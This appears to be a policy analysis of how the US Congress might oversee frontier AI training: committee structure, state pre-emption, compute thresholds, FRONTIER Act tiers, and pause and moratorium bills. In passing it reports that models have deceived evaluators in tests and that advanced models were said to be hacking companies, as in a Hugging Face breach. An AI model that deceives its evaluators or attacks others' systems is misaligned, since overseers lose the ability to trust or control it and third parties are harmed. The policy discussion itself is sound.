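The senators whose committees would lose some authority over AI were unenthusiastic about the plan. Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance chairman, wanted "to see the specifics", and Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the health and labour committee, did not endorse it. Ted Cruz, the departing Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from that committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel,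 but Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming chairs were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. Schumer beat Van Hollen on 1 December and has not taken a public position.

The chairs have practical reasons to object to a new committee, beyond protecting their territory. They already have staff, subpoena powers and bills in progress, while a new panel would need months to hire people and agree on rules. But the milder proposals would take little power from them. A committee that only complements the others could hold hearings and draft a common text, but Energy and Commerce could still delay it. To remove that delay, Congress would have to give the new committee power over legislation, the power the chairs most want to keep.

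### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear research, materials and weapons production under a new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and set up a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee it. The committee had exclusive jurisdiction over "all bills, resolutions, and other matters" concerning civilian and military nuclear power. It was the only permanent joint committee of modern times with authority to legislate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a study of whether Congress should copy the model for intelligence oversight.

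In practice the same 18 people could write a bill, send it to both chambers and settle differences between the two versions. They also had a legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed" of all the agency's activities. The committee used this right so vigorously that the Congressional Research Service suggests there may be no equivalent today.

Critics of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy complained that it used its knowledge to press for more nuclear development. In 1949 its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, urged President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb when most of the Atomic Energy Commission's members opposed it. In 1956 the committee's leading Democrats tried to make the government build power reactors faster than the Eisenhower administration wanted. The following year the committee produced the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what the nuclear industry would have to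 pay after an accident. Stanford University's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, an archive note, credits the committee with a significant role in encouraging peaceful uses of atomic energy. Critics in the 1970s thought this role made it poorly suited to judge whether reactors were safe. Because the committee did much of its work in secret and had exclusive jurisdiction, no rival committee could press their objections.

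The committee's structure may not be entirely to blame. Presidents of both parties wanted nuclear power, and the agency had a legal duty to promote the industry as well as regulate it, so several committees might have backed the same policy. But if there had been a second committee, opponents of a reactor could have taken their evidence there too.

Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 to separate regulation from promotion. The House took away the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's power over bills in January 1977, and the law abolishing the committee took effect that September. Under *42 USC 2258*, every legal reference to the joint committee now means the House and Senate committees with jurisdiction over the subject. The abolition act (U.S. Congress, 1977) also added a section preserving the duty to keep congressional committees fully and currently informed. Congress could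 therefore give committees the same right to information about AI without giving one committee a monopoly on legislation.

That right would be less useful to an AI committee unless other laws changed too. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the nuclear programme, so an order to inform Congress went to the people doing the work. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, Baroness Alexander of Cleveden contrasted early nuclear research in government laboratories with AI, which private companies develop, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. A US agency that sees models only by agreement with their developers might have little to tell a joint committee, even if it shared everything it knew. Congress would first have to give either the agency or the committee a right to information from the companies.

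### Expertise and capture

A small permanent committee can learn a technical subject and remember what a company promised two years earlier, but it also gives the company fewer people to persuade. Overseers can come to serve the industry they oversee, which is known as capture, even without bribery. Members who want a seat on an AI committee often come from districts where AI companies employ people, and they may get most of their information from those companies.

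Jeffries created the House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy in December 2025, with Lieu, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina as co-chairs. Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, joined them ex officio, according to Rep. Lofgren's office (2025). The commission was meant to develop policy with the "innovation community" and the committees of jurisdiction. As a party body, it cannot issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor. The Revolving Door Project's *Letter to Jeffries on AI Commission* (2026) objected to the members' ties to large technology companies, including their investments and campaign money.

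Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reviewed campaign records and found that the five had received outsized support from AI-linked investors, executives and political action committees. Leading the Future, a group with $100 million to spend and OpenAI's president among its largest donors, endorsed Gottheimer even though he had no primary opponent. It spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law.

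The donations show that the industry considered these members worth supporting, but not that the money changed their decisions. Hendrix reports that two technology trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft, while the commission's co-chairs said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". This is one case, and the co-chairs may have had party reasons for rejecting a Republican's draft.

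Ordinary committees face the same pressure. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that, in the week of the November election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to deny committee chairs to allies of the big technology companies and to members who take money from the industry's political action committees. Keeping several committees involved offers some protection, because a company that wins over one chair must still win over the others. This protects less well against inaction, since a company that wants no law may need only one chair to block a bill. A joint committee with strong rights to information and no exclusive control over bills would reduce both dangers if other committees could see its evidence.

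### Where legislators get technical knowledge

Committee members rely on staff to tell them whether a company's answer makes sense. From the early 1970s, Congress had its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment. A board with equal numbers of senators and representatives, and of Democrats and Republicans, decided what the office should study. Its analysts set out the likely effects of different policies without telling Congress which to choose. Supporters valued its independence from the president and industry. Critics said that its studies took too long and that other agencies could do the work. A new Republican majority stopped funding the office in 1995, when it cost roughly $20 million a year. The law that created it remains in force, so Congress could reopen it by funding it again.

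Members now rely mainly on the Congressional Research Service, which explains issues and answers their questions, and on the GAO, which audits federal programmes and has a technology assessment team. Neither has a general right to enter an AI company and inspect a training run. The June draft would have had the GAO evaluate how federal agencies adopt AI and identify laws that "unduly burden" AI infrastructure, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Both tasks would have added to its AI knowledge, but neither concerned whether developers train models safely. In his letter, Luján lists technical capacity and committee structure among the things AI is outpacing, according to MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. A select committee without engineers on its staff would address only the problem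 of committee structure.

British peers discussed several ways of getting expert advice in the June debate. Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat, asked for a cross-party committee of both Houses to take evidence on an AI bill before the government introduced it. He had served on such a committee for the Communications Act 2003. This pre-legislative scrutiny lets members question companies and engineers while ministers can still change a draft without appearing to retreat. But the committee would need a draft to examine, and the government had still not published one.

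Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted a commission like the Warnock committee, which examined human embryology in the 1980s, followed by consultation papers. Such a body could settle moral questions that a bill committee would have no time for, but it would take even longer. The AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and Lord Tarassenko warned that a future government could close it "overnight". He proposed making it an independent statutory body that would advise Parliament as well as the government. Of the proposals, this would give legislators the most direct access to evidence, because the institute has tested unreleased models. His proposal did not win a place in the ballot for private members' bills.

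Other parliaments have gone further in setting up dedicated committees. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025, last updated 25 May 2026) counts action on AI in 68 countries. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies formed a special committee in May 2025 and has held hearings while considering a broad AI bill that the Senate had already approved. Colombia set up a commission of both chambers to review its many AI bills together. An Australian Senate select committee held six public hearings and reported in 2024, and a separate committee on public accounts later recommended a permanent parliamentary body to oversee AI.

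The total of 68 is a poor measure of how many legislatures supervise frontier training. It includes seminars, resolutions and laws against deepfakes, and most of the countries have no company training a frontier model. Their committees may become skilled at judging how people use AI without ever getting access to a developer's logs.

### What Congress could take from the states

American states have passed laws on frontier training, but Congress has not. Congress could move some authority over training to Washington through pre-emption, in which a national law displaces state or local laws on the same matter. President Trump has tried to limit state laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and restrict their access to some federal funds, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026).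 An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still wanted Congress to act.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as Reps. Trahan and Obernolte introduced it, would bar states and their subdivisions from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The word "new" leaves some doubt about how far those laws would still apply. Because the ban covers subdivisions, the New York City Council could not impose such duties either, though nothing in the bill's summary would stop it from holding hearings.

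The authors have changed the reach of pre-emption as the legislation has developed.

| Version | What states would lose | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|
| June discussion draft | Power to regulate how developers build AI models, for three years unless Congress renewed the ban | Rules on the use of AI, and general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced in July | Power to impose new duties on developers in the three areas of catastrophic risk | General laws, rules for companies and people using AI, protection of minors, and rules for the state's own AI |
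| Trahan's rewrite in November | Laws less strict than the federal one | Stricter laws |

State attorneys general would also keep a role in enforcement under the July bill. Those who opted in could receive incident and audit reports and seek civil penalties. But their legislatures would no longer decide what developers had to report, so if Congress set a weak standard, attorneys general could enforce only that standard.

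Supporters of a single national rule object to laws that differ from state to state. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said fifty different state laws could make the United States fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, worries about start-ups having to comply with many states' rules. The start-up argument is weak for frontier training, because the main duties in the federal bill and the leading state laws fall on very large developers, which can afford lawyers in several states.

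A better argument is that a company trains one model for the whole country, even though it can change a chatbot's age checks from state to state. The strictest state can therefore set the rule for everyone, including people who have no vote there. Two states could also demand incompatible tests or reports. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reports that Lieu, who has called for a federal standard, asked the White House and the industry whether they wanted regulation from 17 states or from Congress.

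Opponents doubt that Congress will provide an adequate replacement. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called state lawmakers a "backstop" while Congress stalled on technology. Lofgren, in remarks published by the House Science Committee Democrats, said that Congress should not stop states from protecting people "while we twiddle our thumbs". She did not defend every state law, and noted that California's governor had vetoed some with the support of the state's congressional delegation. The opposition crosses party lines. Lofgren cited a letter from 36 state attorneys general and criticism from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis. Members of Congress had opposed using the annual defence bill to suspend state AI laws in a letter from Rep. Matsui's office (2025).

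Both sides accept that states should have some role, and disagree partly about who should act first. Obernolte wants Congress to define a "federal lane" under its power over interstate commerce and leave states free outside it. Lofgren wants states to experiment until Congress has a framework. But Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that the June draft would have removed state authority over how companies build models, the stage critics consider most important for safety. Congress would not learn how to supervise a training run from experience with state rules on chatbot use.

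Trahan's rewrite would make the federal standard a minimum. States could make up for a weak federal law, and if a federal agency neglected its work, a state could still investigate under its own rules. Developers would get less of the uniformity they want, since California could continue to require more. A compromise could let a company file one common report with federal and state authorities and let states add duties where they found a gap.

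The July bill gives a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. If the ban on state duties took effect immediately, states would lose their power before the federal requirements existed. Congress could avoid that gap by delaying pre-emption until those requirements were in force.

More states may legislate. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. By 4 December, members of Congress had not agreed on whether a federal law should pre-empt state standards at all.

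## How laws set thresholds, licences and pauses for training

A federal or state law on frontier training has to identify the models it covers before anyone knows what they can do. Most of the laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 do this with a compute threshold.

Before a training run starts, a developer can estimate how many operations it will take by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. If a company has 100,000 chips that each complete 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they complete 4 × 10^19 a second and reach 10^26 in about 29 days. An agency can check the estimate against the company's chip purchases and electricity use. It has no similar way to check a model's abilities in advance, because they appear only as training proceeds.

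A law also has to say which computing counts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July, counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. A narrower definition could leave out the stages in which a model trains by acting on real computers.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

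Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If training efficiency doubles every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need 5 × 10^25 in one year and 2.5 × 10^25 in two. A developer could then build the same model, with the same dangers, well below a threshold of 10^26. To keep covering it, the legislature would have to halve the threshold every year. Starting with a threshold of 10^25 would delay the problem by only about 3.3 years, the time efficiency takes to improve tenfold at this rate. Slower progress would give the legislature more time, but the model would still eventually fall below the threshold.

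As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to train models that reach a threshold of 10^26 operations, including companies far behind the leaders. Legislators who want to regulate only the leading developers will therefore want to raise the threshold over time, while those who want to regulate every model with a certain dangerous ability will want to lower it.

Developers can also make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute count. They can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on some of the large model's ability using a fraction of the computing power, or let a finished model work longer on each problem, which uses computing power but involves no training. The FRONTIER Act covers only models that developers train on broad data and design for general use, so a model built solely to design viruses would fall outside it at any size.

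People outside a company usually have to estimate how much computing it uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses published estimates to place Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada below the 10^26 threshold in California's law. Both companies train and release general-purpose models. If a company's total were close to the threshold, an agency would need the company's own records to determine which side it was on.

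A compute threshold is still clearer than what many legislatures have written. Schwab and colleagues found that, in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, three-quarters of the binding instruments relevant to general-purpose AI do not define it. With a compute threshold, a developer can work out before paying for a training run whether it will bring legal duties. The threshold works best as a first filter, alongside some other way to cover dangerous models that fall below it.

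### Who may move the line

A legislature can keep the power to change the threshold or delegate it. A delegated power lets a minister or agency fill in or change a law's details. An agency can usually act faster than a legislature, but it can also weaken the law without a legislative vote.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties. The European Commission can raise or lower that threshold, but either the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, can block the change by objecting within three months of being notified. Either can also extend that period by three months or revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent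 to those of models above it, so it doesn't have to change the threshold each time an efficient model appears.

In California, a state department reviews the definition of a frontier model every year and can recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

The FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce for AI security raise the threshold but not lower it. The commerce secretary would appoint this official, and the bill does not mention a Senate vote. Every two years the under secretary would decide whether an increase was warranted, taking into account advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency". But better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, as the worked example shows. If the under secretary found that dangerous models now fell below the 10^26 threshold, he or she could not bring them back under the law.

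The restriction protects companies from an agency that wants to extend its own reach, and it leaves Congress to decide whether to put new duties on smaller developers. But it guards against the less serious mistake, which is setting the threshold too low. Some companies would then file unnecessary paperwork, and the under secretary can correct that by raising the threshold. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model may fall outside the law until Congress amends it.

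The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, also starts at 10^26 operations, and changing that definition would require a joint resolution of Congress. According to Congress Docket's summary, developers of such systems would have to take part in an evaluation programme run by the Energy Department, and a developer that refused could not deploy its system. The U.S. Senate text defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so a company that kept a research model on its own computers, as OpenAI meant to do with the models behind the Hugging Face attack, would not be deploying it.

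The four arrangements produce different results when legislators do nothing.

| Law or bill | Threshold | Who can start a change | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | 10^25 | European Commission, up or down | The change takes effect |
| California's frontier law (law) | 10^26 | State legislature, with a department's advice | The threshold stays |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 | Commerce under secretary, up only | The increase takes effect |
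| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | 10^26 | A new definition needs Congress's approval | The threshold stays |

### Why Congress cannot copy the European veto

For about fifty years Congress used something like the European arrangement. It delegated powers to the executive and let one or both chambers cancel particular decisions by vote, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck down this legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983.

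Jagdish Chadha stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and in 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The law allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such a suspension, and the House did so in 1975. The Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the House had no such power. The House's vote changed Chadha's legal rights, so the Court treated it as lawmaking, and the Constitution requires a law to pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto. In dissent, Justice Byron White warned that Congress would now have to choose between withholding powers that agencies needed and handing them over with too little control.

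The ruling means Congress could not give itself a one-chamber veto over the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The under secretary would have to publish a proposed increase and take comments before issuing a final rule. The rule would take effect at least 180 days later. Congress could use that time to reject it under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which allows a simple majority in the Senate to pass a resolution of disapproval. But the president could veto the resolution, and would have little reason to sign one that cancelled the administration's own rule.

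If the administration raised the threshold to 10^27 and every Democrat in the new Congress voted to reject the increase, they would still be about 31 votes short of overriding a veto in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, supporters of a change would instead have to win over both chambers and the president. This prevents an administration from quietly narrowing the law, but it also makes the threshold slow to lower. At the assumed rate of progress, after a two-year delay in Congress a developer could train the same model with a quarter of the computing.

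Congress could instead allow an agency to lower the threshold by rule but require a joint resolution to raise it. *Chadha* permits this because a statute may give an agency power to move a threshold in only one direction. Companies would object that the agency could then bring them under the law without a vote in Congress, but Congress could limit that risk by setting a minimum threshold in the statute.

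### Tiers and filings in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act combines its compute threshold with financial tests, so the most demanding duties fall on the richest companies. The dollar figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. Trahan's rewrite could still change these figures.

| Tier in the July bill | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
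| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report when releasing a model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an annual auditor, and file a disclosure statement |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire an independent verification organisation |

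A company has to meet both financial tests, on spending and revenue, to enter a higher tier. A start-up that had spent $8 billion on training but earned only $10 million would stay in the lowest tier, however capable its model was. It would have to tell the government about a critical safety incident, but it would not have to publish anything about the model unless it released it. A start-up with billions from investors can afford lawyers and auditors despite low revenue, though revenue is otherwise a sensible measure of whether a company can. Congress could close the gap by letting companies that spend above a certain amount qualify whatever their revenue.

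The bill's rule for the upper two tiers resembles a licence. Starting one year after enactment, a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it had a current disclosure statement and had paid a fee. A company that grew into the tier later would have 90 days to file. Because the rule covers development, it would apply during training as well as after release.

In the statement, the company would give its names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people. It would renew the statement every year, or sooner if those details changed. The statement would not list the models the company was training, the computing power it planned to use or its safety tests.

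A licensing authority can refuse an application. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would receive a company's statement and publish its name on a list, but the section gives no power to reject a complete filing because the company's plans look dangerous. A developer could therefore comply with the section and then begin a reckless training run. Other parts of the bill deal with outside checks, and separate bills propose emergency suspension.

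A company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years would face a penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for training without a statement. A developer might treat a sum that small as a cost of doing business, but the attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction to enforce compliance, which paying the penalty would not lift.

The filing would still give the government an up-to-date list of the companies that can train frontier models, with their owners and a contact to call when something goes wrong. Congress could make the filing much more useful by adding the expected size and start date of each training run, which developers already need to know to reserve chips.

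### The bills that would stop work

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development. It would also create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to decide what development could resume. According to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, as reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would apply to systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train. That is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

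The pause would begin immediately and end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter. Developers would submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This would be a licensing system, because the department could refuse approval.

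The permanent ban is harder to apply than the pause because it depends on what a system can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their release introducing the bill, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. A second part of the definition covers systems capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Dropping "match" narrows the ban, but a court would still have to decide which domains count and whose performance represents a human's.

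Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive people or modify their own functions. Models have already deceived evaluators in tests, so prosecutors could argue that existing products break the law unless the department's rules specify how serious such a capacity must be.

That uncertainty matters because the penalties are severe. People who violated or tried to get around the bans and the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Prosecutors can measure nuclear material, but they would find it much harder to prove that an engineer knowingly built a system that would outperform people in most domains. The 10^25 threshold is a clearer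 basis for prosecution, which is one reason the pause may be easier to enforce than the ban.

The second proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. It covers any site that develops or operates AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips often need. Sanders introduced the bill in March, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced it with him. Cities and counties have been holding their own votes on data centres.

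The moratorium would have no end date. It would last until Congress had enacted one or more laws that met a list of conditions, and one of those laws expressly ended it. The conditions include

- federal approval of AI products before release;
- policies to prevent job losses from AI and to share the companies' wealth with the public;
- protection against higher electricity bills and environmental harm from new data centres;
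- local power to approve or reject each new data centre;
- union jobs at the sites and no government subsidies.

The moratorium would not stop training runs in existing data centres, so it would do little about a dangerous model already in training. If efficiency doubled yearly, a developer with the same chips could in two years train a model that would now need four times as much computing. The moratorium would limit how quickly the industry could grow, which might matter a great deal over several years. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, to stop companies from moving the work abroad.

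Like the FRONTIER Act, both bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. The superintelligence bill faced "long odds" when Sanders and Casar introduced it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it, but Trump was still telling the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

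### Ending a pause by a vote or through a new agency

An open-ended pause is attractive mainly because it changes who benefits from delay. Today developers can keep training while Congress debates, so a company that wants no regulation only has to keep a bill from passing. During a pause, the same company would have a strong reason to help the government finish its rules. Officials could also write the rules without a more capable model appearing every few months.

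A statutory pause would also apply to every American developer at once. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. Each company decides for itself when that point has come. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) cited Amodei and Hassabis as willing to slow down or pause if others did. Both attached a condition about other countries, which Congress cannot meet by passing a law. Casar acknowledged that some in the industry opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

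Pausing training may do great harm by delaying cures for disease. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalled that his father had died of a disease that was cured a few years later. He argues for slower progress but still rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. If his forecast is even roughly right, each year of an indefinite pause would lead to many preventable deaths. But a few months of unregulated training could kill far more people if the warnings about loss of control are right. Both forecasts are very uncertain, which is a reason to make sure officials can end a pause as well as start one.

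When a pause depends on a new department, the president has much control over how long it lasts. A president could extend the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it early by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules. "Fully staffed" is also a poor legal test, since large departments almost always have vacancies, and companies would probably sue over whether the department had met the test. The bill's drafters could instead name the offices that must be filled and the rules that must be in force, and say who would certify both.

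If ending a pause requires a vote, elected members have to take public responsibility for the decision. But the Senate's 60-vote rule, which now makes it harder to pass new laws restricting developers, would also make it harder to lift the pause. Forty-one senators could keep a data centre moratorium in place after most of Congress had concluded it was no longer needed, and so could a president whose veto had the support of a third of either chamber. The long list of conditions would make a deal even harder, because a senator satisfied with the safety rules might hold out over wages or electricity prices.

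One Congress cannot bind a later one, so a future majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions for lifting it. The conditions would serve as a public bargaining position, which the sponsors would have to defend again when members grew impatient.

Some people who take the risks seriously prefer to prepare for a slowdown before ordering one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar but called for "a more measured approach". Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend policies that would make a slowdown possible if the dangers proved real and do little harm if they proved exaggerated. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies have signed a letter asking the government to help develop tools that would make a slowdown possible. The risk is that Congress would prepare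 for a slowdown and then be unable to agree that it was time to order one.

### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic's delay in training its next model was a small test of a training pause. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off the start of pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of a training run, by at least six weeks, until January. The company said it would use the time to improve its security and alignment work.

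The next day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic has not stopped its other research, so its staff can keep improving their methods during the delay, and a run that starts in January may recover much of the lost time.

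The group expects a different rule in the same announcement to have a larger effect. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. The forecasters estimate that if Anthropic did this throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland projects that this would delay full automation by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

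These figures are medians of very wide ranges, from a model of events that have never happened. The comparison between the two rules is more useful than the exact number of days. It suggests that a law that stops one large training run but leaves research alone may cause very little delay, and that a compute threshold alone does little to slow development. Lifland favours limiting the computing power companies may use for AI research and immediately pausing that research while governments negotiate.

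Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm that the delay took place. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, notes that the company had not published the original November date and that it alone will decide when the security work is good enough. Its author believes that some date did change, because Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Legislators have less information than those investors, and the disclosure statement in the FRONTIER Act would not tell them when a training run was due to begin or whether it had begun.

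## What urgency does to legislative scrutiny

The breach at Hugging Face gave supporters of new AI laws a reason to hurry. On 6 August 2026 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argued that Congress had to pass the AI Kill Switch Act that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill, which Lieu wrote with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. But in September House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed.

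Congress had passed no law on frontier AI training by early December 2026, but a legislature can neglect a subject for years and then act within weeks of a disaster, as Congress did with the USA PATRIOT Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. After a serious AI accident, members would probably take up a bill already in circulation and have only days to decide what to keep in it.

### What members lose when time is short

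In *Fast-track Legislation* (2009), the UK House of Lords Constitution Committee examined how speed affects lawmaking in general. The committee received seven written submissions and questioned 14 witnesses, including ministers, retired officials, lawyers and campaigners. It listed more than 30 bills that governments had fast-tracked over about twenty years. David Miers, a law professor, estimated that these made up less than 5 per cent of all bills.

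A fast-tracked bill goes through the same stages as any other, but with little or no gap between them. Members normally use the gaps to read the bill, talk to people it would affect and write amendments. In 1991 the government asked the House of Commons to finish debating the principle of the Dangerous Dogs Bill by 10 p.m., go through its details until 3 a.m. and complete the remaining stages by 4 a.m. This loss of time is the easiest part of the problem to prove because Parliament publishes its timetables.

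People outside Parliament lose their chance to comment. The Clerk of the House of Commons, its senior official, told the inquiry that in the most extreme cases their ability to comment was "in practice non-existent". Campaign groups confirmed this from experience. But a few weeks can make a considerable difference. A 2008 bill on anonymous witnesses took just under three weeks to pass. Ministers consulted the Law Society, which represents solicitors, beforehand, and the society believed it had influenced the text.

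Without outside evidence, members have to rely on the government for the facts. In 1972, a court ruled around midday that the army in Northern Ireland had no legal power to arrest or search people. By three o'clock the attorney general had promised a new law that day. Parliament changed the law before most members had seen the ruling they were overturning. The Lord Chancellor, who presented the case in the Lords, admitted that he had not read the 30-page judgment, which was still arriving by telex.

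With frontier AI, the government may know little more than the legislature, and both would depend on the developer for information. OpenAI published its full technical report on the Hugging Face breach five weeks after admitting responsibility. If Congress had passed a law within four days of that admission, members would have voted a month before they could read the report.

Several witnesses warned that hurried laws tend to give ministers broad powers and include unrelated clauses. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant, said that officials with one or two measures in "the back pocket" are almost irresistibly tempted to add them. After the Omagh bombing of August 1998, Parliament returned from its summer break to pass a terrorism law in two days. Prime Minister Tony Blair told MPs that the government was also using the law to enact long-held plans on conspiracies to commit crimes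 abroad. The law's main provision was meant to help prosecutors convict people of belonging to a banned organisation on the word of a senior police officer. A decade later, the chief prosecutors in England and Wales and in Northern Ireland knew of no case that had relied on it.

Another example is the anti-terrorism law that Parliament passed in 2001 after the September attacks. In 2008 ministers used its asset-freezing powers against Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank, so a power created in one emergency can be used in a very different one. Slower drafting might not have produced a narrower power, though, since governments also ask for wide powers when they have time.

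Emergency powers can also last much longer than members expect. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, after bombings in Guildford and Birmingham. The Act was due to lapse after six months unless renewed, but Parliament kept renewing it, and many of its provisions ended up in the permanent Terrorism Act 2000. Brice Dickson, a law professor in Belfast, told the inquiry that the renewal debates were short and that MPs received little evidence of how the Act had worked. But the terrorism also lasted for decades, so the powers might have survived even if Parliament had adopted them slowly.

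### Whether haste produces worse laws

The evidence that haste leads to worse laws is weaker than the popularity of that belief suggests. The Law Society told the inquiry that rushed legislation was "invariably bad", but when peers asked for examples of fast-tracked laws that had proved redundant or unworkable, its representative could name only the Dangerous Dogs Act. Lord Baker, who introduced the Act as home secretary, disputed even that example, saying the Act worked until later amendments weakened it. The House of Lords had also considered the bill at a normal pace after the Commons rushed it through.

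John McEldowney, another law professor, conceded that it was difficult to prove what effect scrutiny had on a law's quality. The inquiry relied on testimony and on cases that witnesses chose, which favours well-known failures. It did not compare rushed laws with slower ones on similar subjects. That comparison would be hard because a law written in an emergency often deals with a harder problem.

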